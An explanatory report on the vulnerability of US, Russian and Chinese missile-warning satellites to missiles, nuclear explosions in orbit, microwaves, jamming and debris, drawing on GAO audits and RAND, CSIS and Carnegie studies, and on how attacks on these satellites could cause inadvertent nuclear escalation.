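With a 0.7 chance of success, a shot at a $49 million satellite destroys $34 million worth of hardware on average. The cost of Russian and Chinese anti-satellite missiles is not public, but the United States has paid very roughly $10 million to $30 million each for various versions of its SM-3, the missile-defence interceptor it used against a satellite in 2008. If Russian and Chinese missiles cost a similar amount, an attacker could well spend less on each shot than the satellite's owner loses on average.

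An attacker is more likely to run short of interceptors than of money. To destroy a large constellation, it would need dozens of interceptors ready to fire, enough launchers to fire them within a short time, and accurate tracking of every target. This would be a major operation, much harder to conceal than an attack on a few satellites, which a small specialised unit could carry out.

### Replacing the losses

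Satellites in the LEO layer are designed to last about five years, so a constellation of 100 needs 20 replacements a year. At $49 million each, these cost nearly $1 billion a year, excluding launch. GAO calls replenishment a "must-pay" bill because if Congress stopped funding it, the constellation would shrink even without an attack.

Replacing 31 satellites lost in an attack would take about a year and a half of that production. The owner could recover faster by keeping spares in orbit or in storage, but a stored spare still needs a rocket and a clear launch date. On 5 October 2026, a computer stopped the countdown for a planned peacetime launch of 21 finished SDA satellites with 58 seconds left. The next attempt was five days later, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to make another attempt to launch 21 data satellites* (2026).

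Fast replacement could still discourage an attack early in a long war, because the attacker would have to keep shooting satellites down. But in a nuclear crisis, a government would have to rely on the satellites already in orbit.

### The American plan for low Earth orbit

SDA buys its satellites in batches called tranches and plans to award contracts for a new tranche every two years. The satellites in its Tracking Layer carry infrared sensors and process the images on board, sending down a missile's track instead of the full images. A Transport Layer of communications satellites will relay the data by laser to a satellite that can send it to the ground. The Tracking Layer can't fully do its job without these relays, so an attacker could also interrupt warning by destroying enough of them.

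The demonstration batch, Tranche 0, began launching in April 2023. An SDA official told GAO that it had followed a short-range ballistic missile through its flight. A working system has to detect a launch on its own and report it almost immediately, but an operator had to tell the Tranche 0 sensor when to start recording, and the raw data took several days to reach the ground. The sensor contractor had launched the satellites without onboard data-processing software, and SDA did not load it onto the first of them until March 2025, nearly two years after launches began.

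SDA intends Tranche 1 to be operational from 2027. It will have 126 Transport satellites, 28 Tracking satellites and four more for missile-defence demonstrations. Three launches had put 63 satellites into orbit by 9 October 2026, all of them Transport satellites, Spaceflight Now reported. In July, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) said the first Tracking satellites would launch no earlier than May, 13 months later than originally planned. Officials blamed late laser terminals and sensors, and difficulty making everything work together.

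The 28 Tracking satellites will fly in four rings of seven. In polar orbits at 1,000 km, that arrangement would leave some of the ground near the equator uncovered at times, even if every sensor could see to the horizon. Tranche 1 alone will therefore probably not cover the whole Earth continuously. SDA had hired Raytheon to build a fifth ring of seven to improve coverage of the Indo-Pacific, but the company asked to end the contract before the end of 2023. Its representatives told GAO they had underestimated the software needed for unexpected situations, such as a satellite losing its network connection and having to operate alone.

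Tranche 2 will add 54 Tracking satellites, starting between April and June 2027. SDA ordered 72 for Tranche 3 in December 2025, before the further 36 in July, and plans to begin launching that tranche in 2029. According to its planning documents, the constellation needs satellites from all three tranches, the Transport Layer and the ground system to reach full capability. The constellation is intended partly for missile defence, since an interceptor needs accurate tracks of its target.

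### Medium and high orbits

A satellite at 10,000 km would see about 31 per cent of the Earth's surface, so a layer in medium orbits needs far fewer satellites than one in LEO to cover the planet. The medium layer is also above the reach of most existing interceptors. Space Systems Command is buying it in stages called epochs. Epoch 1 has 12 satellites in two rings, and six of these cost $386 million, about $64 million each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Adds 6 New Satellites to Its MEO Missile Warning Constellation*. The command ordered these six less than six months after cancelling a contract with RTX, Raytheon's parent company, over rising costs, delays and design problems.

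The first six satellites were due to launch in September 2026, but GAO reported in July that the date had slipped to May 2027. Programme officials cited parts shortages, slow deliveries and trouble fitting components together. The second six must launch at least nine months after the first six and are now due in February 2028.

Epoch 2 will add ten more satellites. Their design has passed its final major review, and assembly should start in 2027, according to Space Systems Command's *USSF’s Resilient Missile Warning Program Achieves Critical Design Milestone*. The command ordered them in 2025, two years before the first Epoch 1 launch, so it can learn little from Epoch 1's performance in orbit before building them. GAO estimates that the complete layer will need 24 to 36 satellites.

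The Space Force is replacing SBIRS in high orbits with Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), which has two satellites in GEO and two in highly elliptical orbits over the Arctic. Their sensors will be more sensitive than those on SBIRS, but there will be only four satellites. The Space Force had planned to launch the first GEO satellite in late 2025, then postponed it to March 2026 at the earliest. Breaking Defense (2025) cited development problems and a backlog of launches, while C4ISRNET (2025) attributed the delay to the crowded launch schedule.

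The launch has since slipped again, and a launch-tracking website lists it as planned for 2027 under the mission name *USSF-57*. SatNews (2026) reported a delay of 14 to 18 months for the first GEO and polar launches, which would fit that date. It attributed the figure to GAO, but the report number it gave does not match GAO's annual assessment, so this delay is less certain than those to the other layers.

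Until then, the United States depends mainly on SBIRS, whose oldest satellite in GEO has been in orbit for 15 years. If the SBIRS satellites wear out before the new ones arrive, the United States could temporarily have fewer warning satellites than today.

### What the auditors found

GAO thought SDA's approach showed some promise but concluded that the agency was underestimating how much work remained. SDA had assumed it could buy proven commercial spacecraft and add warning sensors, but contractors found they had to modify the spacecraft and write a lot of new software. SDA also rated the readiness of each Tracking satellite as a whole, which could conceal an unfinished part. One contractor's flight software was at level 4 on a nine-level scale when its contract began, meaning it had worked only in a laboratory. The contractor planned to raise it to level 6 before the final design review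 but did not.

The laser links were another concern. As of July 2025, only two of the four Tranche 0 contractors had shown that their satellites could connect to each other in orbit, and both used terminals from the same supplier. The five Tranche 1 contracts rely on several suppliers, none of which had yet made a laser link in orbit. If the links don't work reliably, data may have to take a slower route to the ground.

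Defence officials told GAO that the most uncertain part of the Tracking Layer was picking out targets against heavy background clutter. Each contractor will have to show in orbit that its combination of sensor and software can do this. SDA replied that its Tranche 0 contractors had already demonstrated the ability with several kinds of target, and some later satellites will use the same sensors and software. Tranche 1 will be the first attempt to detect launches from LEO without an operator telling the sensor to look.

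The ground system has also fallen behind. Each satellite manufacturer supplies its own control system, and a separate contractor, General Dynamics, has to connect them at two operations centres. General Dynamics representatives compared the problem to railway tracks built by different companies that did not line up. The company's estimate for finishing the Tranche 1 work rose from $325 million to nearly $445 million. SDA launched the first Tranche 1 satellites in September 2025 before ground testing was complete, so it might discover some faults only after the satellites were in orbit.

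The military commands that will use the data had little say in what SDA built. Officials from three commands said they could not see how the agency chose its requirements. Some military offices learned about the programme's progress from SDA's LinkedIn page. SDA also had no single schedule linking all the satellites and ground systems, and no reliable estimate of the total cost. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $35 billion on the whole LEO constellation through the 2029 financial year.

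SDA argued that one overall schedule would undermine a structure designed for speed, since each tranche is a separate programme. Older warning programmes with more conventional management have also run late, as the Next-Gen OPIR delays show. But the protection gained from having many satellites depends on several tranches working together, and a delay in the relays or the ground system can hold up all of them. GAO made six recommendations, and the Pentagon accepted five and partly accepted the other.

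SDA has made some progress since the audit. In August 2026, its director said that checks on the satellites launched in July were going much faster than earlier checks (Jewett, 2026, *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster*). These were Transport satellites, so the checks did not test whether the constellation can detect a missile.

### Would a constellation survive a Chinese campaign?

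*The U.S.-China Military Balance in Space* (2025), by Zachary Burdette, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, examines how well US satellites would hold up in a war over Taiwan. Burdette argues that an attacker who can destroy one satellite may still be unable to stop a network from doing its job. Similarly, knowing that a missile can sink a tanker is not enough to work out how much oil would stop flowing. He is responding to the many analysts who have argued that attackers have an overwhelming advantage in space because satellites are fragile and follow predictable paths.

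The study assesses dependence and resilience separately. Dependence is how much worse US forces would fight without satellites, given the alternatives on Earth. Resilience is how well the satellite networks would keep supporting those forces under attack. To estimate dependence, Burdette starts with the missions the United States would need to carry out, above all sinking the ships carrying Chinese troops to Taiwan, and asks what each requires from space. Fibre-optic cables and direct radio links between aircraft, for instance, could replace some satellite communications.

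Burdette assesses resilience by asking whether China has weapons that work against each kind of satellite, whether it has enough of them, and whether it could use them fast enough to affect a war. Burdette is cautiously optimistic, concluding that US satellites became more vulnerable over much of the period after China's 2007 anti-satellite test, but that large constellations and the growth of commercial space companies are now reversing that trend. China could do serious damage, but probably could not quickly and easily deny the United States the use of space. This resilience depends on continued American investment. The United States would find it hard to deny space to China for the same reasons.

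Burdette considers reconnaissance, navigation and communications satellites and excludes missile warning, but the method still applies to it. To attack a LEO warning layer, an attacker would need dozens of interceptors that can reach it and the ability to use them within a short time. An attacker trying to hide a nuclear strike would have much less time than one fighting a conventional war, because wearing down the satellites over days would put the other side on alert.

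The optimistic conclusion is harder to apply to missile warning. A commander looking for ships can often wait for the next satellite to pass, but a ten-minute gap in missile warning could outlast the whole launch. Commercial companies can supply images and communications, and could perhaps relay warning data, but they do not run infrared constellations that could replace SBIRS. The main substitute on Earth is radar, which gives less warning. Large communications networks are already in orbit, but the operational satellites that would spread out missile warning have not yet flown.

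### Russia and China

Neither Russia nor China has publicly described a plan for missile warning on the American scale. Russia has perhaps four working satellites, and losing one could create regular gaps in its coverage. It could absorb a few losses with the ten it plans, but an attacker would still have to disable far fewer satellites than in a large LEO constellation.

Russia would also find it hard to copy the American approach soon. At its recent rate of six warning satellites in 11 years, launching 30 would take about 55 years, and the first would wear out long before the last reached orbit.

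China is in a better position to spread its warning sensors over many satellites. Its known warning satellites are a handful in GEO, but it is also launching communications constellations that it plans to expand to thousands of satellites in LEO, which gives it experience in building satellites quickly and launching them in large batches. It would still need infrared sensors that work against a fast-moving background and software to combine their data, both of which the United States is finding difficult. Because China declares its warning satellites to be communications satellites, outsiders might not recognise the first satellites of such a system.

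## What could disable a large constellation all at once?

A common-mode failure, such as a shared software flaw, could disable many satellites in a large constellation at once. The case for large constellations depends on an attacker having to disable them one at a time.

A hypothetical layer of 100 satellites stops working properly after losing 31. If each satellite has a 10 per cent chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the average loss is ten satellites, and the chance of losing 31 or more is about six in a billion. If instead a single cause has a 10 per cent chance of disabling all 100, the average loss is still ten, but the chance of losing the layer is one in ten.

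Natural events can also disable many satellites at once. In February 2022 a magnetic storm made the upper atmosphere expand, and the extra drag brought down most of the 49 Starlink satellites that SpaceX had launched the day before. Among physical attacks, only a nuclear explosion could disable a large share of a constellation within seconds.

### What a nuclear explosion does in orbit

A nuclear explosion in space creates no blast wave because there is no air to carry one. Most of the bomb's energy leaves as X-rays, with some gamma rays and neutrons. This radiation travels in straight lines to every satellite in view, and its intensity falls with the square of the distance. The X-rays can heat a nearby satellite's surface fast enough to damage it, and they cause current surges in its circuits. The flash also blinds any optical sensor pointed towards it, according to a paper by Salembier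 (2025) in the CSIS collection *On the Horizon*.

The Earth shields satellites on the far side. A satellite at height h₂ is in view of an explosion at height h₁ if the angle between them, measured at the Earth's centre, is less than

θ = arccos(R/(R + h₁)) + arccos(R/(R + h₂))

R is the Earth's radius. For an explosion at 400 km and satellites at 1,000 km, θ is about 50 degrees. The share of satellites in view is (1 − cos θ)/2, or 18 per cent. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) gives a similar figure, about 20 per cent of the LEO band.

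An explosion at that height could therefore immediately damage up to 18 of the 100 satellites. That is fewer than 31, but all 18 would be above the same part of the world. If they all failed, the middle of that region would have no coverage from LEO for about eight minutes, until working satellites arrived from outside it. A missile's engines burn for less time than that. But the more distant satellites might well survive, and the explosion would alert the other side, because the United States keeps sensors in high orbits to detect nuclear explosions.

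Electrons do the slower damage. Fission leaves unstable fragments, which release fast electrons as they decay. The Earth's magnetic field traps many of these electrons. Each one spirals back and forth along a field line, turning around near each end where the field becomes strong enough to reflect it. The electrons also drift eastward, and within hours they form a belt around the planet, similar to the natural Van Allen belts. Even satellites that were on the far side of the Earth during the explosion pass through the new belt repeatedly.

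As electrons pass through a satellite's chips, electric charge builds up in the insulating layers until transistors leak current or stop switching. The solar panels also lose power. Suppose the explosion at first adds k times the natural dose rate, and this excess then decays exponentially with a time constant of τ years. The total extra dose, measured in years of natural exposure, is

kτ

If k is 50 and τ is three months, the satellite receives an extra 12.5 years' worth of radiation. A new satellite built to tolerate ten years' worth would fail after a little over four months, while one built to tolerate 20 would complete a five-year mission. These values are invented, and the real ones depend on the bomb, the place and the orbit. Salembier expects the radiation to stay trapped for weeks or months, while Huber expects damage to continue for months to years. Replacement satellites launched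 during that time would also receive a high dose, so launching spares quickly would help less than after a missile attack.

The explosion could also affect equipment on the ground. Gamma rays that hit the upper atmosphere produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that can damage electronics and power grids. Salembier reports that an explosion at 100 km would expose about 4 million square kilometres of the surface to this pulse. Radiation also strips electrons from atoms in the upper atmosphere, and the affected air can absorb or distort radio and radar signals. A single explosion could therefore impair the satellites, their ground stations and the radars that are supposed to provide an independent check.

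### The Starfish Prime test

The best evidence comes from Starfish Prime, a US nuclear test over the Pacific on 9 July 1962. The 1.4-megaton bomb, more than 90 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploded at an altitude of 400 km. Huber reports that it caused some damage to at least eight of the 24 satellites that were in orbit at the time or launched in the following weeks.

Telstar 1, which relayed the first live television across the Atlantic, went into orbit the day after the test. It worked well at first, but its command circuits failed in November. By then, Soviet nuclear tests in October had added more electrons to the belts.

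Eight out of 24 is a poor guide to what would happen today. The satellites of 1962 had simple electronics and flew in a wide variety of orbits, whereas those in a modern constellation share a few designs and fly at similar heights. Salembier concludes that even nuclear explosions of modest yield have serious long-term consequences, and reproduces a chart from a 2001 US government commission on space. The chart compares the expected lifetimes of four LEO satellites in natural conditions and after a 10-kiloton explosion, which has less than a hundredth of Starfish Prime's yield.

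Predictions remain uncertain. The trapped radiation from Starfish Prime surprised scientists, and Huber notes that when US analysts calculate damage, they have traditionally included only the effects they could model with confidence. Their calculations may underestimate the total damage.

### The reported Russian weapon

In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but said Russia had not deployed it. US officials have since alleged that the weapon would set off a nuclear explosion to destroy whole satellite networks such as Starlink, according to Reuters' *NATO believes Russia is ready to launch nuclear-armed satellite, German media say* (2026). In 2024 Russia denied this and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

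Much of the public discussion concerns Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched shortly before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It orbits at about 2,000 km, where there are few other satellites. Russia said it was testing electronics under radiation. In May 2024 Mallory Stewart, a US State Department official, replied that the radiation there was too weak for the accelerated testing Russia described. Salembier thinks the satellite is probably a mock-up of the weapon, and says an explosion at that height would damage few satellites immediately but could have long-term effects across LEO.

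The US Defense Intelligence Agency repeated the allegation in its October 2026 report, warning of the "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites" (quoted in David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). That number is plausible, since Starlink alone had 7,852 satellites in steady operation in March 2026. A fifth of them would be nearly 1,600, and trapped electrons could disable many more later.

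On 23 November the German broadcasters NDR and WDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch such a weapon before the end of the year. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, examines their reports in detail. According to the reports, the satellite, called Sputnik-S, is complete and has been in storage near Moscow for several years. According to intelligence warnings from early November, Russia could launch it within 60 days, a period that runs into January, and make it operational soon afterwards.

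Lewis, an arms control researcher at Stanford, points out that the reports leave out how confident the analysts were. The reporters variously write that Russia "could" launch the satellite, that Western services assume it intends to, and that it apparently plans to. One of them attributed the information to security and defence experts in Western intelligence services but did not say whether the reporters had seen the underlying document.

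In June, Major General Michael Traut, head of Germany's Space Command, had spoken only of a "suspicion" that Russia might be working on the technology (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). If the November reports are right, the weapon was already finished by then. Traut may have been cautious in public, or the intelligence may have changed. The Russian embassy in Germany called the reports "unfounded", and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they were hardly worth taking seriously. Russia would probably deny the programme whether or not it existed, so the denials are weak evidence.

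Russia has launched military spacecraft twice since the start of November, both times on a Soyuz-2.1b rocket from Plesetsk in northern Russia. It gave no details of the first payload, launched on 7 November, according to Xinhua's *Russia launches Soyuz-2.1b rocket carrying satellite for Defense Ministry* (2026). The German outlets still placed Sputnik-S near Moscow on 23 November, so the 7 November rocket is unlikely to have carried it, though their information may have been a few weeks old.

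The other launch took place on 3 December. The Defence Ministry did not specify its purpose, according to Xinhua's *Russia launches Soyuz-2.1b rocket carrying spacecraft* (2026). The rocket carried several satellites, according to *С Плесецка запустили ракету «Союз-2.1б» с военными спутниками* (2026) in the Russian business newspaper Коммерсантъ. As of 5 December, there is no public evidence that either rocket carried Sputnik-S, but too little is publicly known about the December launch to rule it out. An orbit like that of Cosmos 2553 would be suspicious, but it would not prove that a satellite carried a warhead.

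Russia could use a missile to carry a nuclear bomb up to orbital altitude and explode it there, as was done for Starfish Prime. Early-warning satellites would detect that missile, so a state might instead place the bomb in orbit beforehand, where it could explode without any launch to detect. Huber suggests that a state might also do this because it fears that missile defences, perhaps based in space, would stop a bomb launched from the ground.

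Using the weapon would damage Russia's own satellites and those of its partners, but Russia has less to lose in LEO than the United States. Salembier reports that the United States launched 2,221 satellites in 2024 and Russia launched 60. China, which plans to put thousands of satellites into LEO, would have more reason to object. The explosion would also endanger the International Space Station's crew, which includes Russians.

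### Hardened satellites and cheaper ones

American warning satellites in GEO are much safer from an explosion in LEO than satellites in LEO. They are more than 35,000 km from an explosion at an altitude of 400 km, so the X-rays reach them with less than a thousandth of the intensity they have 1,000 km from the explosion. Most of the trapped electrons from an explosion at low latitudes would stay far below GEO. The main immediate danger is to the sensors, because they face the Earth and might have the flash in view. Satellites in highly elliptical orbit are more exposed to the trapped electrons because they pass through the lower radiation belts on every orbit.

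A bomb that exploded in GEO would be more dangerous to satellites there, but it could not easily disable a whole warning constellation. Two satellites 60 degrees apart in GEO are about 42,000 km from each other, more than three times the Earth's diameter.

Engineers harden a satellite by shielding its electronics with metal, choosing chips that tolerate more radiation, putting thicker covers on the solar cells, and designing circuits that can shut down during a pulse and restart. These measures make the satellite heavier and more expensive, and it often has to use older, slower chips. Shielding works well against electrons but much less well against gamma rays and neutrons, so no satellite is safe close to the explosion.

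SBIRS satellites are hardened against nuclear attack, and the Next-Gen OPIR satellites that will replace them in high orbits are due to be hardened too, according to *Space Force mulling nuclear protection for missile-tracking satellites* (Albon, 2024). Colonel Rob Davis, who oversaw the Space Force's purchases of sensor satellites, acknowledged in July 2024 that for the newer constellations in low and medium Earth orbits, the service had put more effort into tracking fast missiles than into surviving a nuclear attack. It needed the tracking urgently, and hardening was expensive.

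The Space Force was then studying ways to protect later satellites at an acceptable cost. Davis said the results might change future batches of both constellations. It is not publicly known what the study recommended or whether the Space Force changed its designs. If hardening added 10 per cent to the price of a $49 million satellite, it would add about $490 million to the price of a constellation of 100, and the owner would have to pay that again about every five years.

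The new satellites will still tolerate some radiation, because natural radiation at 1,000 km is stronger than in the lower orbits that most Starlink satellites use, and satellites in medium orbits have to withstand the Van Allen belts. But an artificial belt would be harder to survive than five years of natural radiation. Albon also reported in 2024 that the Space Force eventually expected to phase out its older kind of warning satellite and rely entirely on the new constellations. If it does so without hardening them, the US warning system will be harder to disable with missiles that hit one satellite at a time but easier to disable with a nuclear explosion.

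### High-power microwaves

A ground-based microwave weapon could attack one satellite after another without using up an interceptor each time. According to Defense Daily, Ron Lerch of the US Space Force told a conference that Chinese military and academic papers have discussed testing such weapons as a cheaper way to disable large LEO constellations. He thinks China would keep its anti-satellite missiles for large, expensive satellites. He also argues that a ground-based microwave weapon has no commercial use, which suggests a military purpose but does not show how well the weapon works.

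Such a weapon can reach only satellites above its horizon. If they must be at least 10 degrees above it, three or four out of every 100 satellites at an altitude of 1,000 km are within reach at any moment. The rest come into range as they orbit and the Earth turns. One site could aim at every satellite in a polar-orbiting constellation within about half a day, and several widely spaced sites could do it sooner. Attacks at this pace could weaken a constellation during a long war but could not disable all of it just before a nuclear strike.

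These times assume that one pass is enough to damage a satellite, and no state has publicly shown that it can do this from the ground. The attacker's own satellites would face little immediate danger, because a microwave attack does not break its target into pieces. But disabled satellites cannot avoid collisions, so dozens of them would gradually make the orbit more dangerous for everyone.

### Jamming and dazzling

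An attacker who only wants to hide activity in one region can leave most of the constellation alone. In a related argument in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, Ivan Oelrich, Paul van Hooft and Stephen Biddle conclude that armies will still be able to hide from large constellations if they use jammers and lasers on the ground, according to a summary by SIWPS, a research institute at Columbia University. They expect these countermeasures to keep the advantage over satellites in a long competition if armies use them well.

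The geometry partly explains why. If each satellite usefully covers 3.5 per cent of the Earth, the owner has to buy about 29 satellites to keep one more above a given place, while the attacker may need only one more laser to dazzle it. At $49 million per satellite, the owner would spend about $1.4 billion, and a laser probably costs far less. Dazzling also doesn't harm the attacker's own satellites.

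Missile warning is harder to disrupt with lasers than the battlefield surveillance that Oelrich and colleagues consider. A tank stays on the ground near the laser that protects it, but a missile climbs into view of satellites that a laser at the launch site can't reach. When the missile is 200 km up, about 14 out of 100 satellites at 1,000 km have a line of sight to it, and only about seven of them are above the laser's horizon. The attacker would need lasers spread over thousands of kilometres to dazzle the others. Clouds and moist air would also weaken the beams. If several sensors were dazzled at once over a missile field, the owner would have good reason to suspect an attack.

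Jamming has similar limits. If an attacker jams one ground station, the planned American constellation should be able to send its data to another. To cut off the whole constellation, an attacker would have to jam every available ground station at once, and many are on territory the attacker does not control. Jamming can also interfere with the attacker's own communications on the same frequencies.

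### Debris

Debris can reach every satellite that crosses its path, but it usually takes years to do much damage. The expected number of collisions per satellite is roughly

n × A × v × t

Here n is the number of pieces in each cubic kilometre, A is the satellite's cross-section, v is the relative speed and t is the time. Suppose an attacker destroys 31 satellites at around 1,000 km, and each breaks into 1,500 trackable pieces, as a larger Soviet satellite did in Russia's 2021 test. If the pieces spread evenly through a band 400 km deep, a satellite with a cross-section of 10 square metres and a relative speed of 10 km per second has about a 1-in-1,900 chance of being hit in a year. The 69 surviving satellites would together have about one such collision every 27 years.

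There might be 20 times as many fragments too small to track, and one of those would hit a satellite about every 16 months. The risk would be higher at first, while the fragments were still concentrated near the orbits of the destroyed satellites, and each collision would add more. Even so, debris would not disable the rest of the constellation during a crisis.

A small fragment can destroy a satellite. Dalal, Boley and Byers use a standard NASA model in *Space Debris and Nuclear Strategic Stability*, in which a satellite breaks up completely if the impact energy exceeds 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass. For a one-tonne satellite, that takes a piece of about 5 kg at 4 km per second, roughly the highest collision speed in GEO. At 10 km per second, a more typical speed in LEO, 0.8 kg is enough. Smaller pieces can still disable a satellite by hitting a sensor, an antenna or the electronics.

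Dalal and colleagues concentrate on GEO and cite a 2018 estimate that a piece of debris larger than a centimetre would hit some satellite there about once every four years. Such a collision could disable one warning satellite without any attack, but is very unlikely to disable several at once.

Debris is also a poor weapon for any state that wants to keep using the same orbits. Fragments at 1,000 km can stay in orbit for centuries, and the attacker cannot steer them away from its own satellites. Russia has fewer satellites at risk than the United States or China, but it would lose the use of those orbits too.

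## How could an attack on warning satellites lead to nuclear war?

An attack on early-warning satellites could lead to nuclear war even if neither side wanted one. In a conventional war, one side might attack the other's satellites to gain an advantage in the fighting. The government that lost them might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming, or that its own nuclear forces were in danger, and respond accordingly. The most developed version of this argument is *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) by James Acton of Carnegie, which describes three ways such an attack could cause inadvertent escalation, meaning escalation caused by military action that was not intended to escalate the war.

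### Why attack warning satellites in a conventional war?

Entanglement is the use of the same satellites or other assets for both nuclear and conventional missions. According to *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?* (Acton, 2019), the political scientist John Steinbruner seems to have coined the term in 2000. Steinbruner worried that conventional weapons might hit Russian early-warning radars even in a small conflict, because the radars stood so close to a possible war in Central Europe.

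For most of the Cold War, military satellites mainly served the nuclear forces. Harrison, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Escalation and Deterrence in the Second Space Age*, write that either superpower would have regarded an attack on them as a prelude to nuclear war or part of one. In the 1991 Gulf War, the first conventional war in which satellites played a major role, US warning satellites detected Iraq's Scud missiles. They also detected Iran's missiles in 2024. Detecting a launch helps defenders shoot the missile down, because their radars can search in the right direction, which gives the interceptors more time.

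An enemy that relies on conventional missiles has a good reason to disable early-warning satellites. In *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), a collection of Russian and Chinese views, Tong Zhao and Li Bin report that some Chinese experts want China to consider disabling US warning satellites. Destroying them would help Chinese conventional missiles reach targets in the region.

The United States would gain a similar reason to attack Russian and Chinese early-warning satellites if it deployed long-range glide weapons with conventional warheads. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, points out that the two countries' early-warning radars generally cannot detect existing US conventional weapons. Their satellites, however, would probably be the best way to detect the launch of a glide weapon.

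Experts disagree about how likely these attacks are. Acton thinks China and Russia would have strong incentives to attack US early-warning systems in a conventional war. The Russian chapter of *Entanglement* concludes that both sides would probably, but not certainly, leave warning satellites alone. Zhao and Li thought the United States probably overestimated China's willingness to use anti-satellite weapons at all. They considered this misjudgment dangerous because a US government that expected such an attack might bomb Chinese anti-satellite sites on ambiguous evidence. These assessments all came years before the American disclosure of weapons in orbit and the reported Chinese test of autumn 2026.

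### Crisis instability

A state that fears losing its nuclear forces may feel pressure to use them first. Acton calls this crisis instability and considers it the most likely form of escalation if the United States attacks Chinese or Russian systems. China and Russia both worry that the United States could destroy many of their nuclear weapons on the ground and intercept most of the rest.

Suppose the United States and China are fighting over Taiwan, and the United States disables two Chinese warning satellites so that its conventional glide weapons can hit ports and airfields without warning. China also uses those satellites to detect attacks on its missile silos. Officials in Beijing cannot tell which attack the Americans are planning, so they send mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases to make them harder to find. American officials detect the movement and take it as preparation for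 a nuclear strike.

In this scenario, the Chinese government has not launched any nuclear weapons. Acton expects a frightened government to disperse its missiles or make nuclear threats before it considers using nuclear weapons. If it did use them, he thinks it would be more likely to launch a limited strike to scare its opponent into backing down than to try to disarm that opponent.

The danger grows if the target plans to launch on warning, as China may be preparing to do. Acton suggested in 2019 that China might adopt this posture only during a crisis, which is when losing the satellites would do the most harm.

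*Entanglement* includes a Russian assessment that if Russia lost its warning satellites, Moscow might begin preparing to launch its land-based missiles, but under standard procedures would probably wait for radars to confirm the attack. That wait is a possible safeguard, but Russia could also treat the destruction of the radars as confirmation. An enemy that attacked both the satellites and the radars, even for conventional reasons, could therefore remove Russia's main reason to hold back.

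### Misinterpreted warning

A government can also misread an attack on its satellites as preparation for a nuclear strike, even if it is confident its nuclear forces would survive. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning." He gives an example in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, International Security's 2018 summary of his argument.

In one scenario, Russia is firing conventional ballistic missiles at targets in Europe, and US defences are intercepting many of them. To weaken those defences, Russia attacks American warning satellites. But the United States also uses the satellites to defend its own territory against a small nuclear attack. Officials in Washington may conclude that Russia is about to fire a few nuclear missiles at the United States and wants to make sure they get through.

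This conclusion would be plausible. Russian contributors write in *Entanglement* that a limited strategic strike would have to penetrate the other side's missile defences, and that the attacker might need to disable warning satellites first. Russia could therefore attack the satellites in preparation for such a strike, or only to hit an airfield in Poland.

An attacker would have less need to disable warning satellites before a large nuclear strike than before a small one, because the United States has only a few dozen interceptors to defend its territory against intercontinental missiles. Officials who lost the satellites in a war would therefore have particular reason to worry about a small strike, and they would be less able to detect one.

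### The damage-limitation window

Acton's remaining form of escalation can happen even if no one misreads the attack. The United States plans to limit damage to itself in a nuclear war by destroying as many enemy nuclear weapons as it can before launch and intercepting others in flight. It would need reconnaissance satellites to find mobile missiles and warning satellites to direct its defences. If it is losing these satellites during a conventional war, it may fear that it will no longer be able to limit the damage by the time the war turns nuclear.

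In the third week of a hypothetical war over Taiwan, China has disabled several American warning satellites to help its conventional missiles hit bases on Guam and in Japan. Everyone in Washington agrees that this was the purpose. But advisers tell the President that within a few days the United States will no longer be able to carry out its plan for limiting damage. The President could use nuclear weapons now, or threaten to use them unless China stops.

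The United States would be more likely to respond with a conventional attack on anti-satellite weapons deep inside China. Acton considers this escalatory as well, especially if the United States had previously avoided such targets to keep the war limited. Chinese leaders might then fear for their nuclear forces, so a US attempt to protect its satellites could lead to crisis instability.

Acton does not think the United States could take away Russia's or China's ability to retaliate, now or in the foreseeable future. He later added a preface saying so because some readers had taken him to mean that damage limitation would work. He worries that leaders may be reluctant to give up that option in a major war, partly because they may not understand how badly it would probably fail.

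This part of the argument may soon need revising. NBC News reported on 5 August 2026 that a Pentagon review of nuclear strategy would give less weight to damage limitation (Liang, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, 2026). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, is leading the review and does not necessarily want to eliminate the damage-limitation requirement (Arms Control Association, *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2026). The Arms Control Association opposes damage limitation because it encourages Russia and China to launch early in a crisis.

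If the United States dropped the plan, it would have less to lose when its satellites failed, and its opponents would have less reason to fear a disarming strike. But the review is also expected to recommend more options for limited nuclear use in regional wars, which might make a President more willing to answer an attack on the satellites with a small nuclear strike.

### When spying looks like an attack

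*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) argues that a government could easily mistake an intruder who is only copying data from a warning network for one who is preparing to shut it down. Analysts need time to work out what malicious software can do, and they may not have enough in a crisis. Even if they establish that the software can only spy, an attacker could use the same security flaw until analysts find and fix it.

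*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about a crisis between the United States and China. Most cyber attacks require intruders to enter and study the network beforehand, and its operator often cannot tell whether they are preparing an attack or only spying. A state that mistakes spying for preparation might strike first to prevent an attack that nobody had planned.

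Governments have good reason to risk spying on each other's nuclear systems. Each wants to know whether the other is preparing to use nuclear weapons, most urgently in a crisis. That is also when discovering an intruder would cause the most alarm.

Acton describes other ways a government could draw the wrong conclusion. Malicious software meant for a conventional network could spread to a nuclear one, particularly if both use the same satellites. Operators might blame an enemy for a fault caused by old equipment or bad design, especially if they would otherwise take the blame themselves. A government that believed its opponent could attack without leaving a trace might not be reassured by a network that seemed to work normally.

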